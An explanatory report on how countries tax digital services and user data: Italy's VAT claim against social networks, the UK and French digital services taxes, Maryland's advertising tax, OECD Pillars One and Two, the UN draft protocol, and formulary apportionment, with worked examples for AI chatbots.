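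Changing only the wording of its contract should not protect a company, because courts can look past a contract to how the service works. But a company might avoid the tax by changing the product. A network that gave users with strict privacy settings the missing features would fall back into the untaxed first scenario, and it would lose only the data that users had agreed to share to get those features. If the tax on the swap exceeded the value of that data, the company would make the change and the state would collect nothing.

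Users would gain from such a change because they could refuse to share data without losing anything. This answers part of Thimmesch's complaint that tax systems favour services that collect data over those that charge money. A narrow VAT rule of this kind could be worthwhile as a privacy measure, but a finance ministry should not count on it for much revenue.

Italy's original, broader theory would be much harder to avoid by redesigning a service, since a company would have to stop asking for data altogether. It would also apply well beyond social networks. Clifford Chance mentions search engines and audio and video streaming, and Reuters' *Italy pursues payment from Meta, X and LinkedIn in landmark tax case* reports that it could affect almost any company that gives visitors free access to its site on condition that they accept profiling cookies (small files that track what they do online),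 including airlines, supermarkets and publishers.

A newspaper that lets readers open an article once they accept such cookies would owe VAT on the article. Under a cost rule, it would have to divide its newsroom's costs among all readers, including those who read one page and left. It would owe the tax even if it lost money on every reader. An airline would face the same problem with a free fare-comparison page, even though it already charges VAT or other taxes on some of the tickets it sells there.

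The case for taxing data as payment is stronger for supermarket loyalty cards than for social networks. Suppose a basket costs 100 euros before VAT, but 95 for a customer who lets the shop record their purchases. Because the lower price depends on the data, the shop and the customer have in effect valued the data at 5 euros. The shop now charges VAT on 95, as for any discount. If the data were consideration, the shop would owe VAT on 100, which is 1.10 euros more at 22 per cent. The EU court used similar arithmetic in 1988, when it valued a service to a cosmetics company by the discount the company gave in return. No one seems to be pursuing supermarkets on this basis, though the Italian reasoning would apply to them at least as well as to Facebook.

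Because VAT rules are common to the whole EU, an Italian victory would put pressure on other governments to make the same claim. Ashurst reports that the European Public Prosecutor's Office was waiting for the outcome in Italy before deciding whether to act elsewhere. Until the EU courts rule or EU governments amend the directive, the same free account could be taxable in Italy but not in Germany.

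### AI services that reward users for sharing conversations

An AI company that asks users for permission to train its models on their conversations, but gives the same chatbot to those who refuse, is in the first scenario and owes no VAT on the free service. If it neither trains on the conversations nor shows advertisements, the service is a giveaway, and even under Italy's broad theory it would be hard to identify anything that the user gives in return.

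Suppose instead that the company allows 20 questions a day to users who refuse training and 60 to users who permit it. This fits the second scenario better than most social networks do. The model can answer the extra 40 questions without training on them, so the lower limit isn't a technical consequence of refusing, and the company has set it to obtain the data.

The tax office would then have to choose the taxable base. The direct link covers only the 40 extra questions, because the user would get the first 20 anyway. If those 40 cost the company 1 euro a month in computing, the VAT in Italy would be 2.64 euros per user per year, or about 26 million euros for 10 million users. If the tax office counted the whole service, at 3 euros a month, the VAT would be 79 million euros. If the company also sold the larger allowance for 8 euros a month before VAT, the office might prefer that price,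 which gives 211 million euros. The Commission's objection to subscription prices is weaker here, because users would get the same allowance whether they paid or provided data.

A feature that remembers earlier conversations is different because it can't work unless the company stores them. A user who refuses storage therefore loses the feature for a technical reason. Under Medina's approach to consumer law, storing conversations only to provide the feature would not count as payment either. Refusing to allow training on them is a separate choice, and if the company withdrew the feature for that reason alone, the second scenario would apply.

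Companies could also offer the reward as a lower price. If subscribers who allow training pay 15 euros a month before VAT and everyone else pays 20, the discount gives the data a value of 5 euros, as with the loyalty card, and the disputed VAT is 1.10 euros a month. Business customers could reclaim the tax either way. To avoid the dispute, an AI company could give every free user the same allowance, turn training on by default and let people switch it off. If most people left the setting alone, the company would keep most of the data and owe no VAT on the free service.

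## The view that digital revenue should be taxed where users live

To tax the swap between a platform and its users, Italy has to value what each user receives in exchange for their data. A digital services tax (DST) avoids this by taking a percentage of the money a large company receives from paying customers, such as advertisers and sellers. The users' location only determines which country collects the tax. Supporters argue that users help make a platform valuable, so their country may tax the company even if it has no permanent establishment there.

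### What users contribute

HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, made this case in *Corporate tax and the digital economy* (2018). The paper starts from the principle that countries should tax a company's profits where the company creates value. It rejects two other common reasons for taxing foreign technology companies more heavily. One is that they shift profits to low-tax countries, but companies in every industry do that. The other is that they sell into a country from abroad, but that does not by itself create value in the country.

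Users are different, in the Treasury's view, because they do work that a company would once have done itself. People who use a social network supply its photos and videos for free, whereas a television channel has to pay for its programmes. They also spend long hours on the site, which lets the company learn their habits and tailor what it shows them. Each person who joins makes the network more useful to the others, and buyers' reviews build trust in an online marketplace. Searching counts too, because one person's queries help the search engine answer the next person's.

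Under existing treaties, even a million active users in a country do not give a company a permanent establishment there. If the company has a local office, the country may tax only the profit from the work done in that office.

The Treasury wanted to rewrite the treaties so that countries with many users could tax a share of the profit, and suggested taxing revenue until then. In the same month the European Commission (2018) proposed such an interim tax for the whole EU, at 3 per cent of revenue from services whose main value comes from user participation. Member states never agreed on it, and several countries introduced their own taxes.

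### Where users end and customers begin

The main objection is that almost every business now learns from the people it serves. Aslam and Shah mention thermostats, vacuum cleaners, toothbrushes and cars that send data to their makers, and point out that shops already kept customer lists in the late 1800s. They argue that if user data is a valuable input, nearly all businesses use it, and taxing only some of them is ill-advised. Some companies and governments also say that raw data is worthless until someone processes it, in which case the value arises where the engineers work.

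The Treasury had a partial answer. It distinguished people who take an active part in a service from customers who merely leave data behind. A supermarket with loyalty cards, or a manufacturer that monitors machines it has sold, falls on the customer side, and the Treasury did not think the UK should gain a right to tax a foreign company's profit because of such data. (Under Italy's VAT theory, by contrast, the loyalty card is one of the clearest cases.)

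That distinction works for a social network, which would be empty without its users' posts. It works less well for a streaming service that learns from its viewers and lets them share playlists, and the Treasury left that case open. The Treasury also described a marketplace that buys each item from the seller just before reselling it to the buyer. Legally, the company is then a shop and its customers don't count as participants, though they might not notice any difference from an ordinary marketplace.

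These cases are a stronger objection to limiting the tax to digital companies than to taxing companies where their users live. If drivers' data improves cars, the same reasoning would let the drivers' country tax the carmaker. The logical response is a broader rule covering most large companies, which is the approach the OECD took with Amount A.

### Taxing the side that pays

The Treasury considered valuing users' contribution directly, for instance from what a company spends on running a free platform and attracting people to it. This is close to the cost base that Italy uses. The Treasury concluded that it would be hard to work out a fair amount from such figures.

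A DST is calculated from an ordinary invoice instead. If the Portuguese hotel from the VAT example pays a search company 100 euros for an advertisement, and 60 per cent of the people who see it are in France, the French share is 60 euros and a 3 per cent DST on it is 1.80 euros.

Revenue is also harder to move than profit. Li notes in *Privacy Paradox in Digital Service Taxation* that a group can shift profit from a country that taxes it at 20 per cent to one that taxes it at 5. The group cannot easily change where people were when they saw an advertisement. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) states that the tax authority, HMRC, has found no avoidance or fraud since the tax began.

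Taxing digital revenue where users live requires companies to know where those users are. Li warns that this could expose more personal data to companies and tax offices, which is awkward because supporters often present the tax as a check on companies that profit from such data. British law limits the problem by accepting the location it is "reasonable to assume" for a user, and companies may use information they already hold.

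### The UK tax in detail

Part 2 of the *Finance Act 2020* (2020) covers three kinds of service:

- social media, where people interact with one another and see content that other users have posted
- internet search engines, but not a search box that covers a single website
- online marketplaces where users sell to other users, except those used mainly for financial trading

Advertising businesses that benefit significantly from their association with one of these services also count. The tax does not cover retailers selling their own stock online, and the British think tank TaxWatch points out that it also excludes streaming and cloud data services.

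A group pays only if it earns more than £500 million a year worldwide from these services and more than £25 million of that from UK users. The rate is 2 per cent, and the first £25 million of UK revenue is exempt. A search company with £225 million of UK revenue therefore pays 2 per cent of £200 million, or £4 million.

Advertising revenue counts as British when people in the UK see the advertisement. If people elsewhere see it too, the company divides the revenue on a "just and reasonable" basis. Marketplace revenue normally counts as British if either the buyer or the seller is in the UK. Suppose a Londoner buys a £100 lamp from a French seller, and the marketplace keeps £15 as commission. The tax on the commission is 30 pence. If France taxes the same commission under its own DST, the marketplace can claim relief that halves the British tax to 15 pence.

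A company with low profits can choose to pay 0.8 × operating margin × UK revenue above the allowance instead. The operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of revenue, and the law treats a loss as a margin of zero. This method gives a lower tax when the margin is below 2.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 2.5 per cent equals the standard 2 per cent rate.

### How a tax on revenue weighs on profit

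The table shows the tax on £100 of revenue above the allowance at different margins. France charges 3 per cent and has no relief for low margins.

| Operating margin | Profit before the tax | 2 per cent without relief | UK tax with relief | 3 per cent, as in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | £40 | £2, or 5 per cent of profit | £2 | £3, or 7.5 per cent of profit |
| 10 per cent | £10 | £2, or 20 per cent of profit | £2 | £3, or 30 per cent of profit |
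| 2 per cent | £2 | £2, or all the profit | £1.60 | £3, which turns the profit into a £1 loss |
| Minus 5 per cent | £5 loss | £2, which raises the loss to £7 | Nothing | £3, which raises the loss to £8 |

The British relief prevents the tax from causing a loss, but the charge is still heavy. A service with a margin of 2.5 per cent or less pays 80 per cent of its profit, and one with a margin of 3 per cent pays two-thirds. Companies can usually deduct the DST from their profits for corporation tax. At the UK's main rate of 25 per cent, this cuts the cost of each £2 of DST to £1.50, but only for a company with taxable profits in the UK.

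Li thinks critics exaggerate the harm to investment. She quotes a scholar's argument that Facebook would keep serving a country that took 99 per cent of its profit there, as long as doing so didn't reduce its profits elsewhere. But this is an argument for taxing economic rent, which a digital services tax (DST) does only roughly because it taxes revenue. At a rate of 2 per cent, a marketplace that makes a profit of 3 on every 100 of revenue owes the same 2 as a search engine that makes 40. The size thresholds exclude small companies, but many large companies have thin margins.

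Advertisers and sellers also can't reclaim a DST, so any of the tax that a platform adds to their bills becomes part of their own prices, as the sawmill's turnover tax did.

### France and the rest of Europe

France's tax dates from 2019. It applies to groups with more than 750 million euros of revenue from taxable services worldwide and more than 25 million in France. A group that passes both thresholds pays tax on all its French taxable revenue.

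The French law defines its scope by how a company earns money, whereas the British law names types of service. France taxes businesses that connect users with one another, such as marketplaces, and businesses that sell advertising targeted with users' data or sell that data for advertising. It can therefore tax revenue from a targeted advertisement in a mobile game. The UK would not tax that revenue unless the game were also a social network or its advertising were tied to one of the other two services the British law names.

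The UK's digital services tax raised £380 million in 2021-22, nearly 40 per cent more than the government had forecast. Receipts rose to £576 million, £678 million and £808 million in the next three years, and reached £944 million in 2025-26, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). At a rate of 2 per cent, that implies at least £47 billion of taxable UK revenue. Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026) reports that only 32 companies paid. HMRC spent £6.3 million setting up the tax, so it is cheap to collect, but it supplies only about 0.1 per cent of HMRC's tax receipts.

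Yanatma reports in *Taxing tech* that France collected 680 million euros from its tax on digital revenue in 2023, over 80 per cent more than in 2020. Italy collected 434 million that year, Spain 345 million and Austria 103 million.

European tax rates on digital revenue range from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent in 2026. Yanatma lists Denmark at 2 per cent, France, Italy and Spain at 3, Portugal and Switzerland at 4, Austria at 5 and Hungary at 7.5. Turkey cut its rate to 5 per cent this year and will cut it again to 2.5 in 2027. These taxes do not all cover the same services. Poland's 1.5 per cent applies to streaming and audio-visual services, which the British and French taxes largely exclude. Belgium, Czechia, Latvia, Slovakia, Slovenia and Norway have announced plans for a tax or shown interest in one.

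On 21 November 2026, António Costa, who chairs the EU leaders' summits, revived the idea of a single EU digital tax by including one in his proposal for the 2028-2034 budget. Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*, describes a 3 per cent tax on online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data. Companies would pay it if they had more than 750 million euros of worldwide turnover and more than 50 million euros of digital revenue in the EU. The tax would be charged on top of the national ones, and the money would go to the EU budget.

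After the leaders met, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026) reports that Ireland has vowed to oppose the tax, and new EU taxes need every member state's consent. Talks on the necessary directive are targeted for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026).

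The Commission expects about 5.9 billion euros a year. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a 5 per cent tax could raise 37.5 billion in 2026. That is equivalent to 22.5 billion at 3 per cent, nearly four times the Commission's figure. The Commission's estimate is easier to believe, because receipts in the four countries above came to under 1.6 billion euros in 2023.

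### Maryland's advertising tax

In 2021 Maryland became the first US state to tax digital advertising revenue. The tax applies to companies with at least $100 million of revenue worldwide and $1 million from digital advertising in the state. The rate rises with the company's worldwide revenue, from 2.5 to 10 per cent. A company taxed at the top rate with a 10 per cent margin would owe its whole profit on Maryland advertisements in tax.

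Opponents of Maryland's digital advertising tax rely on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that bars states from taxing online commerce when they don't tax similar offline commerce, and Maryland has no equivalent tax on billboards or newspaper advertisements. A state judge struck down the tax in 2022, both under that act and on constitutional grounds. Maryland's highest court set that ruling aside in 2023 because the companies that sued should first have gone through the state's tax appeals process. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Maryland could not forbid companies to show the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills, because the ban restricted their speech, but it did not strike down the tax itself.

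Much therefore depends on whether online advertising has an offline equivalent. Li, drawing on the legal scholars Kim and Shanske, argues that it does not, because platforms tailor advertisements to each person and can charge by the click. Under the barter argument, online advertising also differs because a social network receives its users' data in return for the service, while a billboard owner receives nothing from passers-by.

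Maryland charges sales tax on many digital products, but in practice not on those that people get in exchange for their data. Thimmesch criticises this preferential treatment. The advertising tax can be seen as a substitute for the missing sales tax, with advertising revenue as a rough measure of what the data was worth. It is an imperfect substitute, because it also applies to advertisements that use no personal data, and its rate depends on the company's worldwide size, which is unrelated to what a Maryland user gave up.

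### Which AI revenue these taxes reach

In 2018 the Treasury said it still had to consider how much user participation mattered to businesses based on AI. A chatbot whose maker trains on users' conversations resembles a search engine that improves with each query. If the maker doesn't train on those conversations, the users look more like ordinary customers. Much of a language model's value also comes from text that people had already published. Many of those writers may never use the chatbot, and a tax based on where users live gives the writers' countries nothing for their contribution.

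How far existing laws apply depends on how the company earns its money.

| Source of revenue | UK | France | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements beside AI answers in a search engine | Taxed | Taxed if targeted with user data | Taxed |
| Advertisements in a separate chatbot | Taxed only if the chatbot counts as a search engine | Taxed if targeted with user data | Taxed |
| Chatbot subscriptions | Taxed in part if the chatbot counts as a search engine | Not taxed | Not taxed |
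| Fees per token paid by businesses | Probably not taxed | Not taxed | Not taxed |
| Free tier without advertisements | Nothing to tax | Nothing to tax | Nothing to tax |

British law does not define a search engine. *DST16200*, a page of HMRC's *Digital Services Tax Manual*, gives the term its ordinary meaning of a service whose core purpose is to let people search for webpages or information across the internet. It describes results as usually appearing as a list of links or other information, and does not mention AI. An AI-written summary at the top of a results page is part of the search engine, so revenue from the advertisements around it counts towards the Digital Services Tax. A separate chatbot is harder to classify, because people use it to find information but also to write letters, translate and program. Another page of the manual limits the category to services whose core purpose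 or business involves running a search engine, which favours excluding the chatbot.

In August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that functions as a search engine because it can search the web in response to prompts. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of the search function in the EU. The decision has no effect on tax and does not bind the UK, but it would help HMRC to argue that the ordinary meaning of "search engine" has changed.

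The classification matters more in Britain than it would in France. The UK taxes all the revenue connected with a covered service, so if ChatGPT were a search engine, both subscriptions and advertising would count, except for a reasonable share attributed to uses other than search. OpenAI might still owe nothing, because the low-margin calculation produces no tax on a loss, and Ramzanali (2026) reports in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that the company is not profitable. But OpenAI would have to show a loss on the UK service in particular, which means deciding how much of its model training costs to assign to British users. Italy's cost-based VAT raises the same accounting problem.

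Costa's EU proposal follows the French approach. It would cover a chatbot's advertising revenue but not its subscriptions or usage fees. Ramzanali lists a tax on AI revenue as a separate option from a DST, and an AI revenue tax could cover subscriptions and usage fees.

In Europe, taxing digital revenue where users live would add a second tax, which businesses could not reclaim, to services that already carry VAT. The case is stronger in US states that charge no sales tax on chatbots, though extending the sales tax to chatbots would fill the same gap.

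A free chatbot without advertisements generates no tax under any version, however many people use it, because it has no revenue. Once the company sells targeted advertisements beside the answers and passes the thresholds, France can collect 3 per cent of what advertisers pay to reach people there, even if the answers have not changed.

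## The view that multinational profits should be shared among countries by formula

Most digital services taxes take the same percentage of a company's revenue whether it makes large profits or none. Governments could instead add up a multinational group's worldwide profit and divide some or all of it among countries by a formula, for instance in proportion to sales. A country whose residents use the group's free services could then tax part of its profit, even if the group had no office there.

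### Why profit ends up far from users

Under most tax treaties, the country where an asset is located has the first right to tax the profit from it. A factory's location is obvious, but a search algorithm is treated as located wherever its legal owner is. The Congressional Research Service's *International Tax Proposals Addressing Profit Shifting* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that many US multinationals have sold the rights to such assets to their own foreign subsidiaries, which serve customers outside the United States.

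Tax law tells the two companies to use an arm's-length price, the price unrelated companies would agree on. But unrelated companies rarely sell each other search algorithms, so a tax office has little to compare the price with. If the subsidiary pays too little, it keeps profit that would otherwise go to the country where the engineers did the work.

The country where the users live collects little tax even if the group's companies charge each other the right price. Suppose a search group has revenue of 100 billion euros a year, 4 billion of it from advertisements seen by people in one country. Its sales office there costs 100 million a year to run. The subsidiary that owns the algorithm reimburses the office and adds 10 per cent. The country taxes the office's profit of 10 million at 25 per cent and collects 2.5 million. It would collect no more if twice as many people there used the search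 engine.

### Amount A step by step

In June 2021 the G7 finance ministers backed a two-pillar plan from OECD talks among 139 countries. More than 130 countries endorsed the main figures that October. Under Pillar One, countries would gain the right to tax part of the profits of the largest multinational groups if their residents were customers or users, and governments would give up their digital services taxes. Pillar Two was a minimum tax of 15 per cent.

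Amount A is the profit that Pillar One would reallocate. Negotiators first meant it for digital companies, then extended it to all industries except finance and extractive industries such as oil and mining. The calculation for the search group, which makes a profit of 30 billion euros, has five steps.

1. The rule covers a group if its worldwide revenue is above 20 billion euros and its profit is above 10 per cent of revenue. The search group passes both tests.
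2. The first 10 per cent counts as an ordinary return and stays under the existing rules. That is 10 billion, which leaves an excess of 20 billion.
3. A quarter of the excess is Amount A, so 5 billion.
4. Countries share Amount A in proportion to the revenue that arises in each of them. The country with 4 per cent of revenue may tax 200 million of profit, which yields 50 million at a rate of 25 per cent.
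5. The countries that already tax this profit give relief, so that the group does not pay twice.

Users who pay nothing affect the fourth step because advertising revenue counts as arising in the viewer's country, as it does under a digital services tax. For online marketplaces, the Congressional Research Service describes an even split of revenue between the buyer's country and the seller's.

A country's share therefore depends on what advertisers will pay to reach its residents. If a country has 10 per cent of the search group's users but only 1 per cent of the group's revenue, because advertisers pay little to reach them, it may tax 50 million of profit. A country with 1 per cent of the users and the same advertising revenue could also tax 50 million.

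The next table gives the tax that a country with 4 per cent of a company's revenue would collect, and compares it with a 3 per cent tax on the same revenue. All amounts are in euros.

| Company | Revenue | Profit | Amount A | Country's tax on its share | 3 per cent tax on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search group | 100 billion | 30 billion | 5 billion | 50 million | 120 million |
| Online marketplace | 100 billion | 12 billion | 500 million | 5 million | 120 million |
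| AI developer | 30 billion | Loss of 10 billion | None | None | 36 million |

A country would collect more from a company through the 3 per cent digital services tax (DST) than through Amount A unless the company's profit margin were above 58 per cent. A government that gave up its DST would need to make up the difference from groups that the DST does not cover, such as drug makers and luxury brands. The marketplace would gain most from the switch, because its profit margin is thin and Amount A depends on the margin.

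The AI developer owes nothing under Amount A, however many people use its chatbot, because it has no profit to divide. (The 36 million in the last column is based on a tax that covers subscriptions and usage fees, which the French tax does not.) If the company can deduct earlier losses from later profits, as corporate tax usually allows, users' countries may also wait several years for any tax after it starts making money.

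A free chatbot can also reduce the tax these countries collect from a profitable group. If the search group spends another 10 billion a year on a chatbot that brings in no extra revenue, its profit falls by a third, to 20 billion. Its excess profit halves, and so does the tax collected by the country with 4 per cent of its revenue, from 50 million to 25 million.

### The 15 per cent minimum

Pillar Two applies to groups with revenue of at least 750 million euros. If a group pays less than 15 per cent tax on its profits in a country, a government may collect the difference as a top-up tax. Suppose the search group's subsidiary makes 10 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. The rules exempt profit equal to a fixed share of physical assets and wages, which will eventually be 5 per cent. If the subsidiary has 20 billion of data centres and wages there, 1 billion is exempt. The top-up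 is 10 per cent of the remaining 9 billion, or 900 million.

The low-tax country may collect the 900 million itself, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's country may. If neither does, other countries where the group has a company may collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. A country where the group has users but no company gets none of it.

Users' countries may still gain a little indirectly, because Pillar Two's minimum tax gives groups less reason to keep their sales offices' profits low. Moving 100 euros of profit from a country with a 25 per cent rate to one with a 5 per cent rate used to save 20 euros in tax, and now saves about 10. But that is still an incentive to move profit, and Pillar Two does not change the treaty rule that assigns the algorithm's profit to its owner's country.

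The United States has its own minimum tax on the foreign profits of its multinationals. It lets a group use high taxes in one country to offset low taxes in another, whereas Pillar Two applies its minimum rate to each country separately. After Congress considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors, known as Section 899, the G7 agreed to accommodate the American system. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced the resulting side-by-side package, which 147 countries and jurisdictions support.

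The Congressional Research Service describes the package as an exemption for US multinationals, but they can still owe domestic top-up taxes, which remain a primary way to protect local tax bases, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. If the search group is American and the low-tax country has such a tax, that country still collects 900 million. If the country has no such tax, no other country may collect the money under Pillar Two, and the group owes only the American minimum tax. If the group were French, France could collect the full amount.

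Other countries also lose the power to tax American groups' domestic profits when US tax credits push the groups' US tax rate below 15 per cent. The package includes a review planned for 2029. EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) quotes Kenneth Kies, the US Treasury's assistant secretary for tax policy, who wants the deal locked in "so that there's never even a thought of reversing what was done."

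### How Pillar One stalled

The OECD published a treaty text for Amount A in October 2023, but governments have not signed it. The treaty is very unlikely to take effect without the United States, where many of the largest multinationals have their headquarters. US approval would probably require Congress to act.

The US government had a financial reason to hesitate. When an American company pays income tax abroad, it can usually subtract the payment from its US tax. If the search group were American and paid 50 million in a user's country under Amount A, the US Treasury could receive up to 50 million less. The company might be no worse off, and it would no longer have to deal with a different DST in each country. The Congressional Research Service suggests that US companies might therefore prefer Pillar One, even though it could be costly for the United States.

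It also gives an objection of principle, that economists see profit as a return to the investor and not to the consumer. That is a reason not to credit a person who looks at an advertisement with earning part of the company's profit. But it doesn't settle which government may tax the investor's return, which is the question treaties exist to answer. The users' country provides the market and the legal system that let the company earn money there.

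Alvarez & Marsal's *Taxing the Digitalized Economy* (2026) reports that by January 2026 technical complexity and political differences had stalled the talks, although countries had broadly agreed which groups to cover and how to avoid double taxation. In March, according to an earlier issue of EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026), the Treasury official Rebecca Burch said that Pillar One was not the framework for new talks. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said at the same meeting that the talks would resume during the year. In May, Kies called Pillar One "dead" but described a "constructive dialog" on how to tax digital companies.

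Countries in the OECD talks settled on a threshold, a percentage and a sourcing rule in 2021, but they have since gone back to discussing what the problem is. Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) describes the goal as a "shared understanding" of the challenges that the digital economy creates for tax. Later that year, participating countries asked the OECD to plan how to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Countries that want revenue from foreign platforms in the meantime can fall back on DSTs.

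### The United Nations talks

Developing countries have pursued a separate route through the United Nations, where governments are negotiating a tax convention and a protocol, or supplementary treaty, on cross-border services. The first full draft of the protocol appeared on 20 July 2026. It covers services delivered over the internet with minimal human involvement, such as online advertising, search engines, social media and cloud computing, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026).

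The draft would let a country tax income from these services even if the company has no physical presence there, for instance because the end users are there or the user data comes from there. The usual method would be a tax on the gross payment, up to a maximum rate that negotiators have left blank. A company could instead choose to pay tax on its net profit, based on a "reasonable allocation" that takes account of the country's share of revenue.

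In *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* (2026), published by ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries, Frederik Heitmüller contrasts this loose wording with the formula in the UN's model treaty. Article 12B of the model multiplies a company's local revenue by its profit margin and lets the country tax 30 per cent of the result. The search group has 4 billion of local revenue and a 30 per cent margin, so the country could tax 360 million of profit, compared with 200 million under Amount A.

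Heitmüller also finds a loophole in the draft. A company that places a few employees in a country might owe tax there only on the income those employees earn for it, which could be a small part of what it makes from the country's residents. Unlike the model treaty, the draft also does not refer to the whole group's profit, so a group could leave little profit in the subsidiary that provides the service.

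A tax on payments works best when the customer is in the taxing country and can withhold the tax from the payment. If the Portuguese hotel buys advertisements that people in France see, France has the users but cannot make the hotel withhold tax. If users provide only data, there may be no payment to tax. The Tax Justice Network (2026), an advocacy group, warns that the draft assumes a "payment stream that may not exist" and asks negotiators to work out how to determine revenue in such cases.

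In the same round of comments, American business raises the opposite concern. The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2026) objects that a tax on gross payments falls even on companies that make losses, and that companies with millions of customers often cannot tell where end users are or where data comes from. The location objection is weaker for advertising, since companies already estimate viewers' locations for the British digital services tax. It is stronger for the origin of data, which may pass through several companies before anyone earns money from it.

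The choice between gross and net tax matters a great deal for AI developers. If negotiators set the maximum gross rate at 5 per cent, the loss-making developer in the earlier table, with 1.2 billion of revenue from the country, would owe 60 million in gross tax. It would choose the net tax, under which it would owe nothing. The Tax Justice Network complains that an unrestricted choice turns the gross tax into a maximum, because a company pays it only when the net tax would be higher. The NFTC sees relief for companies without profits as the purpose of a net tax.

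Developing countries also want the protocol to mention AI services explicitly, according to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026). The Tax Justice Network reads the draft as already covering AI services that meet the general definition. An explicit mention would prevent disputes about what kind of service a chatbot is, such as Britain's dispute over whether one counts as a search engine.

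Several countries could claim tax on the same payment, for example if engineers work in one, the customer is in another and the users are in a third. Heitmüller suggests that negotiators borrow from Amount A's sourcing rules, so part of Pillar One may be useful even if the treaty never takes effect.

The draft also leaves open what happens to existing treaties, which cover more than 80 per cent of cross-border services by value but only 11 per cent of low-income countries' imports of services. If the protocol applied only where there was no treaty, it would change little for most of this trade but could matter a good deal to low-income countries.

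The latest negotiating session began in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and was due to run until about 10 December. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* describes a revised draft of the main convention, dated 16 November, that leaves several of the most important questions unresolved. The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page the group keeps updating, reports that at the end of the first week Ireland, speaking for all 27 EU members, called for the protocols to be optional. The United States withdrew from the talks in February 2025 and has said it will oppose their outcome. Negotiators aim to send final texts to the UN General Assembly in September 2027.

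### Dividing all profit by formula

Amount A leaves most profit under the existing rules. A more ambitious proposal, unitary taxation with formulary apportionment, treats a multinational as a single company and divides all its profit among countries by formula. American states have long used such formulas to divide the profits of companies that operate in several states. The Tax Justice Network (2025) wants to build the method into the UN protocol and argues that it would give countries, especially poorer ones, a fairer share of taxing rights.

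The strongest argument for sharing profits by formula is that the price a subsidiary pays its parent for the rights to the algorithm would no longer affect anyone's tax. One company's cost is the other's income, so the two cancel out in the group's accounts. Tax offices would not need to find out what an unrelated buyer would have paid, and a group would gain nothing by placing the algorithm in a low-tax country.

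Sharing profits by formula would also let companies deduct costs, which a digital services tax does not, and it would apply to carmakers as well as social networks. Much of the preparatory work has been done. Pillar Two already starts from the profit in companies' financial accounts, and negotiators spent years deciding where revenue arises for Amount A.

The next table compares the methods using the search group and the country where it earns 4 billion of its 100 billion euros. The last row is based on the assumption that the country has 4 per cent of the group's sales, 0.2 per cent of its payroll and none of its physical assets.

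| Method | Profit the country may tax | Tax at 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 10 million | 2.5 million |
| Amount A alone | 200 million | 50 million |
| Article 12B of the UN model | 360 million | 90 million |
| All profit, by sales | 1.2 billion | 300 million |
| All profit, by sales, payroll and assets equally | 420 million | 105 million |

The country would collect 300 million if the formula used sales alone, and about 100 million if it gave sales, payroll and assets equal weight. Countries with many customers would therefore argue for sales, while those with many offices and factories would argue for payroll and assets. Each country could also pick the formula that suits it. Suppose the group's home country has 60 per cent of its payroll and assets but only 30 per cent of its sales. If the home country allocates profit by payroll and assets while all the others use sales,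 governments would together tax 130 per cent of the group's profit.

A shared formula would avoid this, but it would take far more revenue from the countries where groups now report their profits than Amount A would. Governments could not agree to move a quarter of the largest groups' excess profit, so they seem unlikely to agree to move all of it, and the United States would probably object more strongly. The full formula also divides the ordinary profit from running a factory, so a country that makes goods for export could lose tax if the formula gave sales most of the weight.

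Companies would also adapt to the formula, because each factor works partly like a tax on whatever it measures. If the formula includes payroll, a company that hires in a high-tax country also moves some of its profit there. For this reason, many American states have reduced the weight of payroll and property and now rely mainly or entirely on sales, since customers are harder to move.

### What would stand for users or AI

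A sales formula counts users only through the money that advertisers and customers pay. To count free users directly, governments would have to add another factor, such as the number of users, which the Tax Justice Network wants multinationals to report for each country. If the formula weighted sales and users equally, the country with 1 per cent of the search group's revenue and 10 per cent of its users could tax 5.5 per cent of its profit, or 1.65 billion euros. With sales alone, the country could tax 300 million euros.

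Counting users is simpler than valuing data, but it gives the same weight to someone who searches fifty times a day and someone who visits once a month, and companies would have to remove fake and duplicate accounts. A user count would also divide profit that has nothing to do with free users. If half the group's profit came from renting computers to businesses, countries with many searchers would receive part of that profit. Governments could divide the profit from each line of business separately, but they would then have to split shared costs between the lines, which is one of the complications that hindered Amount A.

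In 2018 the European Parliament voted to include the volume of users' personal data, alongside labour, assets and sales, in the formula for a proposed common EU corporate tax. Member states never adopted the tax. The volume of data is a poor guide to its value, since an hour of video takes far more storage than a year of search queries. A company could also lower the share of its profit assigned to a country by keeping less data on users there.

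Counting AI data centres, or the computing done in them, in the formula would reward the countries that host the machines and tempt companies to move them. Companies choose these sites for electricity, land and tax, and a data centre in one country can serve users everywhere. If physical assets made up a third of the formula and a country had a tenth of the search group's assets, it could tax 1 billion of the group's 30 billion profit. At a rate of 25 per cent, the group would save 250 million a year by moving those data centres to a country without corporate tax.

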